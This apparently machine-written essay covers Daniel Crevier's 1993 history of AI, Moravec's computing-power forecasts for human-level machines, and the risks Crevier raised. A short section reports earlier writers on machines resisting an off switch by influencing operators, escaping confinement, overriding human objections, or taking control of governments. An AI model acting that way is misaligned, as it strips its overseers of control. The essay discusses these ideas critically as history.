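# Daniel Crevier's 1993 chapters on machines more intelligent than humans

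## Who was Daniel Crevier, and why does his history of AI end with the future?

Daniel Crevier (born 1947) is a Canadian engineer and entrepreneur. His 1993 book, *AI: The Tumultuous History of the Search for Artificial Intelligence*, covers the field from its founding in 1956, and later writers on AI forecasting have drawn on it. Most of the book is about the past, but it ends with machines more intelligent than people. Crevier expected computers to take one step toward that, acquiring common sense, by about 2020. He made this prediction just after the AI industry of the 1980s had collapsed, when few researchers still gave dates for anything like human-level intelligence.

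Superintelligence means a machine that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. The idea was already old in 1993. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good had written of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a definition that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation. Human equivalence is the point at which a computer's raw processing power matches an estimate of the human brain's. A computer could reach human equivalence and still do nothing intelligent, because the definition covers only processing power and not the programs.

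### Crevier and his book

Crevier took his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1974, just as American funding for AI research was drying up. In 1979 he founded Coreco, short for Contractual Research Company, which became an imaging and machine-vision business. The Canadian firm Dalsa bought it in 2005. He also taught, and the book's entry in the ACM Digital Library lists his affiliations as Coreco and the École de technologie supérieure, the University of Quebec's engineering school.

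Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, complained that AI's insiders and developers had written most of the field's histories, usually from a narrowly American point of view. The complaint only partly applies to Crevier: he worked in the technology and had an MIT degree, but he ran his company in Canada and was not one of the founders whose story he told. By his own account, the field's promises had attracted him. He recalled reading in the early 1980s about expert systems, programs meant to capture a specialist's decisions on a narrow task, and thinking that they were on the horizon "or, at most, just over it".

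Basic Books published the 386-page history in April 1993. Some catalogues, including Open Library, list a 1992 edition, but the copyright date is 1993. Crevier interviewed many of the people he wrote about, including Marvin Minsky and Patrick Winston of MIT, and Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon University. The publisher marketed the book as part intellectual history and part business history, and Crevier covered the money in AI as closely as the ideas.

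The book is roughly chronological. Around page 65, Crevier describes how freely the US Defense Department's research agency, later called DARPA, funded early AI. By page 96 he reaches Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford, and a few pages later the perceptron, an early neural network whose limits Minsky and Seymour Papert set out in 1969. The funding cuts of the 1970s follow by page 117. Expert systems and the companies that sold them take up much of the book from about page 160 to page 210, and the revival of neural networks comes at pages 214 to 216. By then the history has reached the mid-1980s, with about 170 pages left, including the notes and index.

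Part of that space went to unfinished work, especially on common-sense reasoning, the everyday inferences about people and objects that humans draw without effort. One reader on Goodreads cited an example from the book, in which a team of researchers needed three months to make a computer understand two sentences: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." To connect them, a reader must already know that death is permanent, that news of it travels, that Wellington had fought Napoleon, and that a soldier can grieve for an enemy he respected. Nobody had found a practical way to give a machine this knowledge. In its description of the book, the publisher called common sense "the next necessary breakthrough" and said that researchers hoped for it early in the 21st century.

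The publisher's description ends with questions that Crevier discussed with the leaders of AI, and these lead from the field's history to its future. One is about the nature of mind and soul. If a program can do what a mind does, it becomes harder to say what else a mind consists of. Another is whether humans will one day have to share the world with entities smarter than themselves. This goes beyond the first question, because a machine might outperform people whether or not it had anything like a soul. A third question in the description is whether people could rely on such machines for vital decisions in business, science and law, "and even moral choices". This question of trust could arise well before any machine surpassed humans in general.

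In a review reprinted by the bookseller Fishpond, Hilary Burton of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported that Crevier ended his history by asking whether humans were creating the next species of intelligent life on Earth. He thought the answer would be a major concern of the twenty-first century.

Crevier probably ended his history with the future because of how the field began. The scientists who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 started from the proposition that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, and they expected to see it done within their lifetimes. A history of a project with a stated goal has to address that goal. By 1993 AI had repeatedly and publicly failed to reach it, but nobody had shown that it was impossible. Crevier could have ended with those failures, but he chose to ask what would happen if AI achieved the goal later than the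 founders expected.

### What a reader in 1993 had already heard

Such a reader had good reason to be wary. In 1957 Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music of real aesthetic value. In 1993 a human still held the chess title. Good kept revising his forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. By 1970 he had moved to 1994, give or take ten years, so this last forecast could still come true when Crevier's book appeared.

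Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. American Heritage (2001) quoted that prediction alongside his statement from 1982: "The AI problem is one of the hardest science has ever undertaken."

Muehlhauser went back to the original sources and found that later accounts had exaggerated the overconfidence of early AI researchers. Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would within twenty years be capable of any work a man can do comes from a passage on economics, where he also argued that people would keep their advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Many computer scientists were also less optimistic than the field's founders. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27 percent expected machines with adult human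 intelligence within 20 years and 32 percent in 20 to 50 years. The largest group, 42 percent, thought it would take more than 50 years.

Crevier was careful with this material too. In 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach that quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". This forecast is still one of the most quoted in the history of AI. On page 96 Crevier repeated the quotation but reported that Minsky had vehemently denied saying it and sent out a letter denouncing the article. Darrach had also written that the robot Shakey, suitably equipped, could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth. Crevier corrected this, writing that Shakey "could barely negotiate straight corridors".

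The main trouble was that AI programs worked only in the laboratory. Early systems solved small puzzles by searching through possibilities. The number of possibilities multiplies with each element added to a problem, so a method that handles a toy version can stall on a real one. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill made this "combinatorial explosion" central to a report for the British authorities, who then ended most of their support for AI. In the United States, DARPA lost patience at about the same time. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, told Crevier that researchers "were caught up in a web of increasing exaggeration." Having promised DARPA too much in one proposal, they felt unable to promise less in the next. This criticism is surprising from Moravec, who was himself the best-known forecaster of human-level machines in the 1980s.

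Crevier drew the lesson in several places, three of which Muehlhauser quotes. In the preface Crevier wrote that the techniques of the 1960s and early 1970s had proved useful only for "carefully simplified problems in restricted areas". On page 144 he described older researchers realising during the 1970s that "their schedule had been way ahead of reality". On page 196 he wrote that by the end of that decade the intelligent machine "seemed no closer than at the end of the 1960s". He also treated Hubert Dreyfus fairly, a philosopher who had attacked AI's methods in 1965 and whom many in the field dismissed. Muehlhauser counts Crevier among the historians who thought Dreyfus was right on many points, but prone to overstatement and needlessly rude.

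The cycle then repeated with more money involved. The first commercially successful expert system, R1 (later XCON), configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemicals firm DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 more in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

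The savings did not last. Expert systems could not learn, they made grotesque mistakes on unusual inputs, and people had to update their rules by hand. Burton passed on a joke from DEC that XCON had replaced 75 people and needed 150 to maintain it. In 1987 the market for specialised AI computers, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed within a year as ordinary workstations caught up. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme to build machines that could converse and reason like people, closed in June 1992 with its main goals unmet, ten months before Crevier's book went on sale. Moravec, in a review of Harvey Newquist's *The Brain Makers* (1994), another history of the period, classed the episode among the decade's smaller speculative bubbles.

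This time, some of the people involved had seen it coming. At a 1984 panel of AI researchers, which Crevier recounts on page 203, the moderator, Drew McDermott, spoke of a "deep unease" among colleagues who had been in the field for more than a few years, and warned of an "AI winter". The panellists had in mind something like a nuclear winter, in which pessimism among researchers would spread to the press, the press would frighten funders, and serious research would stop.

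The second boom was mostly about selling narrow programs, and unlike in the first, hardly anyone promised human-level intelligence. A collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser analysed has only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extended the trend in computing power until it met an estimate of the brain's. Muehlhauser warns that the collection is patchy, so an absence from it proves little, but it fits Crevier's remark on page 144 that AI researchers seemed to have "learned to guard against exaggerating the accuracy of their current theories". Crevier made his own forecast after spending several chapters explaining why others had largely stopped making them. He knew how earlier predictions had fared, and his account of them gave readers grounds to doubt his own.

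### How reviewers took it

The book got attention well outside computing. Igor Aleksander, a British neural-network engineer, reviewed it in *Nature* in July 1993 under the headline "Ambitious intentions". The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge reviewed it in *Science* in August under "Grand Hopes", and Janet Vaux's piece in *New Scientist* was headlined "The search for machines with a soul". All three headlines emphasise aspiration rather than engineering, but they are weak evidence of what the reviewers thought because editors often write the headlines. Historians reviewed the book later, with Charles Fair writing in 1995 for a journal on the history of the behavioural sciences and McKevitt (1997) for the British Society for the History of Science.

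Of the trade notices, Publishers Weekly's review of *AI* bears most directly on the ending. The anonymous reviewer opened with the prediction about common sense and 2020, which suggests that at least one professional reader considered it the most newsworthy part of the book. The reviewer then objected that Crevier had set aside the "commanding implications" of his own forecast in favour of the field's social history, and that by documenting so many jolts and starts he "diminishes the dislocating effect" of meeting an intelligence greater than our own. The objection is shrewd, because someone who has just read three hundred pages of disappointed hopes and cancelled grants will tend to see a superior machine as one more episode, probably delayed. The reviewer concluded that the book resembled "a sermon preached to believers" and would appeal mostly to AI's followers.

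Burton, by contrast, treated the closing question about a new species as the book's conclusion and did not suggest that Crevier had dodged it. She disliked the title, however, writing that AI had promised great things that often failed to appear and that the general effect was "more disappointment than tumult". She still recommended the book for computer and technology collections.

The two reviews are compatible. Crevier did raise a very large question, but at the end of a long book about something else, so a reviewer with one paragraph to fill could fairly stress either fact. A programmer's 2010 comment on Goodreads began "We're all doomed!" and summarized the conclusion as a forecast that humans would probably design the computer intelligences that replace them. The same reader was annoyed that Crevier, after describing decades of exaggerated hopes and saying that AI people were now more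 careful, made "a whole bunch" of crazy predictions of his own. This is one anonymous opinion, written seventeen years after the book came out, but the history in the book's first two hundred pages gives readers reason to raise the same objection.

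## How did he use computing power to date human-level machines?

Crevier's best-documented forecast is that machines would have common sense by about 2020. It covers only that ability and does not give a date for hardware that matches the brain or for a machine that can do everything a person can. The Publishers Weekly notice that reports the forecast gives no derivation, no estimate of the brain's computing power and no view on how long the programs would take to write.

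Forecasters at the time usually dated human-level machines by hardware extrapolation, which means extending the trend in computing power until it reaches human equivalence. The few forecasts that Muehlhauser found from the two decades before Crevier's book all used this method. Moravec made most of them and published his calculations. The figures below are his, and Crevier may or may not have based his date on them.

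### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Moravec became interested in raw speed while working on simple stereoscopic vision in the early 1970s. The laboratory's PDP-10 computer, which ran at just under 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), was far too slow to do it in real time. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that his adviser John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, thought existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec disagreed, estimating that the brain performs about 10¹² switching operations a second, roughly a million times what the PDP-10 could manage.

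In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he named seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning as the tasks on which computers had disappointed most. He thought a major reason was that the machines were still 100,000 to a million times too slow. If he was right, predicting when computers would have common sense depended at least partly on predicting when they would be fast enough.

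For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec replaced the count of switching operations with a comparison between the retina and a robot's vision program. The retina is the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Physiologists understand it better than almost any other part of the nervous system, and much of what it does is detect edges and movement. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out the steps. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying signals from one patch of the image, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement. The retina's work therefore comes to

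100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec then scaled the estimate for the retina up to the whole brain. In 1988 he scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ operations a second. In 1998 he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gave 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 100 million MIPS.

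Neither figure is the power needed to simulate a brain cell by cell. Dividing 10¹⁴ operations a second among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions a second, which Moravec conceded was probably too few to simulate a real one. His hardware estimate instead assumes that somebody has found very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together.

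Moravec used the chess computer Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, its specialised chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer, about one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about that fraction of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support because Moravec had no independent measurement of how much of a brain chess can use, and a different guess would have supported a different total.

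The journal published replies to the paper, beginning with Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. Another commentator, Anders Sandberg, doubted that the retina could represent the rest of the brain, because it is flat, highly optimised and fairly uniform, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He also preferred counting neurons to comparing volumes. By his count the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and he concluded that Moravec's total might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. This seems to be a mistake, because those ratios give 10¹² to 10¹³ operations a second, which would make Moravec's 10¹⁴ too large.

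Sandberg's other estimate was higher. He divided the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of roughly 100 neurons and assumed that each column connects to 1 percent of the others, giving 10¹⁴ links. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction to handle, the total is 10¹⁶ operations a second. Moravec replied that counting switching events is a poor measure of computation, because what matters is the end result, "not the fuss in doing it". His reply is reasonable, though his own first estimate had also counted switching events. The two men had produced figures that differed by a factor of 10,000.

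### From an estimate to a date

A forecaster needs a starting point and a doubling time to turn an estimate into a date. The table is an illustration, not a calculation by Crevier or Moravec. It starts from a 10-MIPS computer in 1990 and treats one instruction as one operation.

| Operations per second for the brain | Doublings needed | Date if power doubles every 2 years | Every 18 months | Every year |
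|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 20 | 2030 | 2020 | 2010 |
| 10¹⁴ | 23 | 2036 | 2025 | 2013 |
| 10¹⁶ | 30 | 2050 | 2035 | 2020 |

Two of the nine dates match Crevier's forecast of 2020, but picking out those two would prove nothing. The table is more useful for showing which errors change the date most. If the brain estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by only three to seven years. If computing power doubles every two years instead of every year, even the date for the lowest estimate comes twenty years later.

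According to Moravec, the time computers took to double in capacity fell from two years after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. This is why his forecast barely changed between his two books, although he had raised his estimate of the computing power needed tenfold. In 1988 he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10¹³ operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. Ten years later he expected home computers to reach 10¹⁴ before 2030.

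The date also depends on how much somebody will pay, and Moravec's forecasts moved later in large part because he came to expect less money. In 1974 he thought that wiring together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers could provide enough power within about ten years, given a few billion dollars and an effort like the Apollo programme. By the end of the decade he no longer expected such a programme, and he allowed 20 years for a project on the scale of the nuclear weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s he thought even a supercomputer for AI was unlikely, so he turned to the price of ordinary machines.

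Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, gives his position in June of that year, two months after Crevier's book came out. He still put the brain at 10¹³ operations a second and expected sufficient hardware in less than fifty years. He treated software as a separate question, and hoped to answer it by building robots whose abilities would grow in roughly the order in which animals evolved them:

- 2000 to 2010: robots with the brainpower of a reptile, running fixed programs at 1,000 MIPS.
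- 2010 to 2020: mammal-class robots that learn from their own successes and failures, at 30,000 MIPS.
- 2020 to 2030: primate-class robots that rehearse their actions in an internal simulation of the world, at 1 million MIPS.
- 2030 to 2040: human-class robots that reason and understand language, at 3 million MIPS.

The last figure is less than a third of his own estimate for the brain, a gap he did not explain.

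In this scheme, machines gain common sense before full human ability, so someone in 1993 could expect common sense around 2020 and human-level machines a decade or two later. Factory supercomputers of about 2010 would build what Moravec called a robotic version of common-sense physics, made up of thousands of learned models of how everyday things behave. The robots of the 2020s would carry those models on board. A later robot, told that water was running into a bathtub, would simulate the overflow and go to turn off the tap.

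### Does faster hardware produce intelligence?

Human-level machines would need programs as well as hardware, so a correct date for the hardware would not be enough to date the machines. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguished grind from insight. People are fairly good at predicting the results of grind, meaning sustained work and money, and the steady improvement of computer chips is an extreme case. Insight is much harder to date. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859, because nobody could sensibly have predicted when a proof would come. They called forecasts like Moravec's "Moore's law hence AI", after the rule of thumb that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years. Such a forecast is valid only if its author has shown that AI needs no new insights, and they found that authors often did not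 show this.

Moravec replied that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but the power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. Researchers began on machines that cost as much as a supercomputer. As funding tightened and the number of research groups grew, they moved to cheaper computers that were hardly any faster, ending with $10,000 workstations in the mid-1980s. On this account, the failures Crevier chronicled are weak evidence of what AI could do with adequate machines. After 1990 the power available to a single AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs improved. Those that read printed text, for example, became good at around 10 MIPS and could learn unusual typestyles from examples at 100 MIPS.

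Hanson, an economist, doubted that this evidence supported the general claim. The successes came from chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting, where everyone agreed that computer speed limited progress. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields for that reason. They worked on problems where they thought progress depended on how much a program knew, and they explained their slow progress by the amount of knowledge someone would have to encode. If they were right, faster computers would not help them much.

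Hanson also objected that if the speed of a researcher's computer sets the pace, a funder should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec took this seriously enough to build a small model. In it, a thousand researchers, each with a computer that starts at 100 MIPS and doubles in power every year, reach human equivalence in year 20. If the funder dismisses half of them and spends the savings on hardware, the rest reach it in year 19. If only ten remain, each using a $10 million machine, they reach it in year 14. But Moravec did not believe that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, which conceded part of Hanson's point. Hanson replied that a proper model would need to include how many trials AI requires and how that number depends on people as well as machines.

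The argument was weakest on common sense, which is mostly a matter of knowledge. Moravec said that intuition would need "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" as well as fast computers. Hanson asked whether researchers would acquire that knowledge as fast as hardware improved. Moravec answered that computer power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances", and he hoped that a future robot industry would gather the data. A forecaster in 1993 who expected machines to have common sense around 2020 therefore needed a reason to think the knowledge would be ready by then too.

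Past AI forecasts give no reason to trust a date because of who proposed it. Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, made from the 1950s onwards. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years or more. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put its arrival 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Crevier's forecast does not fit this pattern neatly, because he predicted a lesser achievement and put it 27 years away, just outside that range. Armstrong and Sotala found some forecasters who had broken the problem into parts or built a model, including David Waltz, who made the third of Muehlhauser's hardware forecasts.

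AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned version of the same collection. Its editors cut the 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey summaries and entries that were not really about general AI. The median date stayed at 2030 under Armstrong and Sotala's interpretation of the predictions. The editors also found that people who volunteer a prediction in public, as Crevier did, tend to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys.

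### How the forecasts turned out

The hardware half of Moravec's 1988 forecast came true early. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about six million dollars, into a machine that ran at more than 10¹³ operations a second. By Moravec's 1988 estimate, this matched the computing power of a human brain, but the machine produced nothing like a human mind. Hardware could evidently reach human-equivalent power years before anyone knew what software to run on it. Moravec had never said that hardware alone would be enough. He noted that such machines were not available for robotics, and that the robots he was then helping to build had about the brainpower of a guppy. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an attack on this style of forecasting, has an imaginary Moravec predict human-level AI for about 2010, but the real Moravec's date was for a sufficiently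 powerful supercomputer.

Large-scale training supplied much of what was missing. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, learned by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, so nobody had to encode its knowledge by hand. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts the computation used to train it at about 10²³ operations. A computer running at 10¹³ operations a second would take more than 300 years to do that. Moravec's estimate was for running a finished mind, and the computation needed to produce one turned out to be a separate and much larger quantity.

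Moravec partly anticipated this. In 1998 he expected supercomputers at the factory to do the learning and copy the results into cheap robots, each "born" fully educated. AI companies now work in much the same way, though their systems learn from text instead of the robot experience he expected. He did not work out the economic consequences of copying. In the same paper he asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to develop one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. Being able to copy the result millions of times justifies the expense, and companies have since spent far more than that on training a single model. His condition that a humanlike machine must first cost about $1,000 was therefore too strict.

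The quality of the training methods also mattered. Alexander discusses a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used a later version of Moravec's method. She compared the computation needed to train an AI with several biological quantities and put human-level AI in the 2050s. Cotra was roughly right about the growth of spending and the falling price of computation. She expected better algorithms to make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200 percent. Together with faster growth in computing power, this made effective computation grow 10.7-fold a year, instead of the roughly 3.6-fold she had expected. As in the table above, a wrong growth rate affected the forecast more than a doubtful estimate of the brain. Alexander reports that another analyst put the measured rates into an updated version of her model and got a date of 2030.

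Yudkowsky had objected that a new approach to AI would probably make such calculations irrelevant. Alexander judged that, as of early 2026, no new approach had done so, and that most of the improvement since 2020 had come from more computation. So Moravec was right that computing power would do much to determine how fast AI progressed, even in acquiring knowledge, once researchers had a method that turned computation into knowledge.

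Crevier's date for common sense, "2020 or so", was about right if it allows for a few years either way and if common sense means inferences expressed in words. In 2020 GPT-3 could draw many everyday inferences from ordinary prose, though it also made mistakes that no child would make. Later models became far more reliable, and a current one can explain, without special preparation, why Napoleon's death might have saddened Wellington. The accuracy of the date is little evidence that Crevier's reasoning was sound, because forecasters in 1993 were not expecting a language model trained on text.

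Full human ability has taken longer. Early in 2026, Alexander still placed human-level AI in the future. Citing measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, he wrote that models could already do most tasks that take a person seconds, were progressing through those that take hours, and were about to reach those that take a full day. By late 2026, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

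## What dangers did he see, and what place did he leave for humans?

Crevier closed with a question about a next intelligent species, which matters most for the fate of humans. The Goodreads reader took him to mean that machines would probably replace them, but Burton reported the question as open, so the reader may have overstated Crevier's certainty. A more immediate worry was whether people could rely on such machines. Crevier also thought that a machine could in principle support a human mind, which would give people a way to join their successors.

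Reviewers and critics reported these views but little of Crevier's reasoning for them. Moravec published his reasoning on the same questions at length, but Crevier may not have shared it.

### Replacement and dependence

Machines could replace humans without attacking them. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, quotes a passage from *Mind Children* in which Moravec wrote that machines "merely as clever as human beings" would have enormous advantages in competition. They would not tire, and they would cost less to produce and maintain than human workers, so an employer could use more of them. On this account, the harm comes from ordinary commercial choices, because firms save money by replacing their staff and lose business if they refuse. Although no machine wanted power and nobody intended the result, people end up with less and less to offer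 that anyone will pay for.

The novelist Samuel Butler described a similar prospect in 1863. He wrote, "We are ourselves creating our own successors," and recommended destroying every machine. Crevier considered the prospect as the head of a machine-vision company.

Relying on machines can go wrong in two ways. A machine may be less capable than people think, as when expert systems made grotesque mistakes on unusual cases. Or it may be so much better than people that nobody can check its decisions. In 1966 the British writer Maxwell Cade considered what this second possibility would mean for governments. A nation that built a machine with superhuman judgement would want its advice on major questions of policy. Limiting the information it received would make the advice worse, but giving it everything would in effect surrender the country to it. Cade expected some government to do so anyway,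 because a nation led by such a machine would soon dominate the others. The rest would then have to do the same or submit, and he thought the process would end with a single authority ruling the Earth.

Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus*, from the same year, also begins with an arms race, but its computer improves itself until it can take control of the planet. Cade's governments choose to give control away, and Crevier's question about reliance is closer to that concern because people also choose whether to rely on a machine.

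DEC's reliance on R1 was an early, mild case. People had to update the program's rules by hand, so some of the staff still had to understand the work. A system that learned by itself would remove that unintended safeguard.

### Would safeguards have worked?

The Publishers Weekly notice of the book mentions no safeguards, but other writers had already found problems with the obvious ones. In Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, machines with a built-in rule "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" end up interfering in every part of human life and lobotomizing anyone who resists. Good doubted that an off switch would stop a machine able to influence its operators, and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that nobody could keep such a machine confined.

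A program without common sense cannot tell what counts as harm in an unfamiliar situation, so it will misapply a built-in rule against causing harm. If machines acquired common sense around 2020, as Crevier expected, this problem would shrink. But common sense would not help with machines like Williamson's, which could understand that people object and still put the rule first.

### Moravec's case for building successors

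Moravec agreed that intelligent machines threaten human existence but argued for building them anyway. On pages 100 and 101 of *Mind Children*, he asked why people should rush into an era of such machines and answered that "we have very little choice, if our culture is to remain viable". He thought that sooner or later something will happen that a small or technically weak culture cannot survive, such as an unstoppable virus, a major asteroid, the expansion of the Sun, an invasion from the stars or a black hole. Larger disasters happen less often than smaller ones, so a culture that keeps growing may be able to withstand each one by the time it comes. Moravec concluded that a culture that grows fast enough has "a finite chance of surviving forever".

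Some simple arithmetic shows what he meant. Suppose that a culture has a probability p₁ of being destroyed in the first century, p₂ in the second, and so on. Its chance of surviving forever is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

If the risk stays at 1 percent a century, the culture has a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years and no chance of lasting forever. If the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every century, the chance of lasting forever is about 98 percent. That chance stays above zero only if the risks shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Moravec was betting that growth would make them shrink that fast, and that a culture could not grow quickly enough without intelligent machines.

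The argument supports building such machines eventually more strongly than it supports rushing to build them. The Sun will not swell into a red giant for about five billion years, and asteroids large enough to threaten the whole species are extremely rare. Taking another century to make the machines safer would barely increase those risks. A deadly virus could appear much sooner, but fighting one might not require machines that can outcompete people. Moravec's calculation must also include the danger from the machines. If building them carries a 20 percent chance of destroying the culture, it makes little sense to build them early to avoid a 1 percent risk.

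Julius Lukasiewicz wrote in 1974 that human survival might depend on building an ultraintelligent machine early, or that the machine might take over and make the human race redundant. He did not resolve this dilemma. Moravec could accept both possibilities because he cared about the survival of a culture and was willing to count machines as its members.

His view of evolution explains why. In *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) described human DNA as a tape of about a billion carefully chosen bits. Evolution found them by chance, as many variations died out and the few successful ones were copied. It took at least three billion years to produce nervous systems that could learn. Moravec called learning "a faster kind of evolution", which stores its information in changeable connections between cells. People can also pass on what they learn without passing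 on their genes. If culture is the inheritance that matters, machines that carry it forward are descendants, which is why he called them "mind children".

The comparison with children is attractive but incomplete. Children usually take over as their parents age, after years of being brought up by them, but machines that outcompeted people could displace them in the prime of life. Someone who cares about the people alive today, and not only about what they have learned, has no reason to think Moravec's kind of survival is enough.

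Crevier's phrase about a next species fits this picture of descent, but neither Burton nor Publishers Weekly credits him with arguing that people must build successors to survive. According to Publishers Weekly, he sets aside the implications of his forecast to concentrate on AI's social history, so if he made that argument, he probably did not pursue it at length.

### Mind uploading

Succession would look different if people could become machines themselves. Mind uploading means copying the working structure of a person's brain into a computer so that the mind continues there. Moravec described a way to do it gradually, with the patient awake:

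1. A robot surgeon opens the skull and scans a small clump of neurons near the surface of the brain.
2. The surgeon writes a program that behaves as the clump does, and runs it on a nearby computer with the same incoming signals.
3. The patient presses a button that temporarily connects the program in place of the clump. If the program is accurate, the patient should notice no difference.
4. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the idle neurons.
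5. The surgeon repeats the process with neighbouring clumps until the computer has taken over from the whole brain, then disconnects the old body and installs the computer in a new one.

The patient never loses consciousness, or even a train of thought. Moravec also suggested a gentler route, in which an implanted computer would tap the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. The computer would learn from the signals passing through and slowly take over functions as the brain failed, until the patient's mind had been uploaded.

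He also offered a quicker method, which was to scan the whole brain at once and build a new person from the scan. This method shows the usual objection to uploading most clearly. If the scan leaves the original unharmed, there are now two people, and the one on the operating table would not agree to be killed just because the other was doing well. The new person seems to be a copy, and killing the original during the scan would not change that.

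Moravec replied that a person is a pattern and a process, and that the material carrying them does not matter. The body replaces most of its atoms over the years, yet nobody thinks a man of fifty is a copy of the boy he used to be. If the process continues in a computer, so does the person. He accepted that several copies of one person could then exist, and even welcomed this, because enough copies in different places would make permanent death very unlikely.

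His reply shows that personal identity does not depend on keeping the same atoms, but it does not settle the case of two copies. The copies start with the same pattern, then become different people as their experiences diverge. They cannot both be the same person as the original without being the same person as each other. Gradual replacement avoids this problem because there is only ever one patient. Anyone who objects to it also has to say which clump of neurons killed the person when it was removed. But a change can be complete even if no single step was decisive, as when somebody removes a heap of sand one grain at a time.

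The button in the third step can show that the program works as a replacement for the neurons, but not whether the patient's experience has survived the operation. An accurate program sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the neurons did, so the patient will report that nothing has changed, even if the program produces none of the experience that had gone with those signals.

Another difficulty with joining the machines to keep up with them is that people would probably have to live alongside superior machines for some time first. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power did not cover simulating individual cells, but his surgeon has to reproduce the behaviour of real neurons closely. Moravec did allow for merging several simulations into one more efficient program. Even so, uploading would probably need more computing power than human-level AI, as well as scanners that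 nobody had in 1993.

Those who did join would soon change. Moravec expected an uploaded person to think perhaps a thousand times faster, because the program would not be limited to the speed of neurons. He speculated that eventually a "supercivilization" would combine all the life of the solar system and spread outward, "converting non-life into mind". Humans would be its ancestors and part of what it was made from. Even on Moravec's own view of identity, it is doubtful that an individual person would survive in it, because a pattern that keeps changing and merging with others eventually stops being the same pattern.

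### Crevier on survival in a machine

Crevier approached the subject through religion, writing that the Judeo-Christian belief in survival after death was "not incompatible with the idea that the mind emerges from physical phenomena". The historian David Noble quoted the remark in *The Religion of Technology*, and *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, an essay on technology and faith, repeats it. Crevier reasoned that a mind consists of information and organisation, which need some material to carry them. A brain carries them at present, but a machine might too. The essay credits Noble with the quip that followed: "Christ was resurrected in a new body; why not a machine?"

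This brings Crevier close to Moravec's idea of a person as a pattern, but his claim was more limited. He argued only that two beliefs are compatible, which doesn't mean that either is true or that people should want to be uploaded. His premise also leaves a gap, because minds may arise from physical processes and still need the particular ones that happen in brains. The philosopher John Searle had argued in 1980 that brains produce minds through their biology, and that running the right program is not enough. If Searle was right, an upload would behave like the dead person but have no mind.

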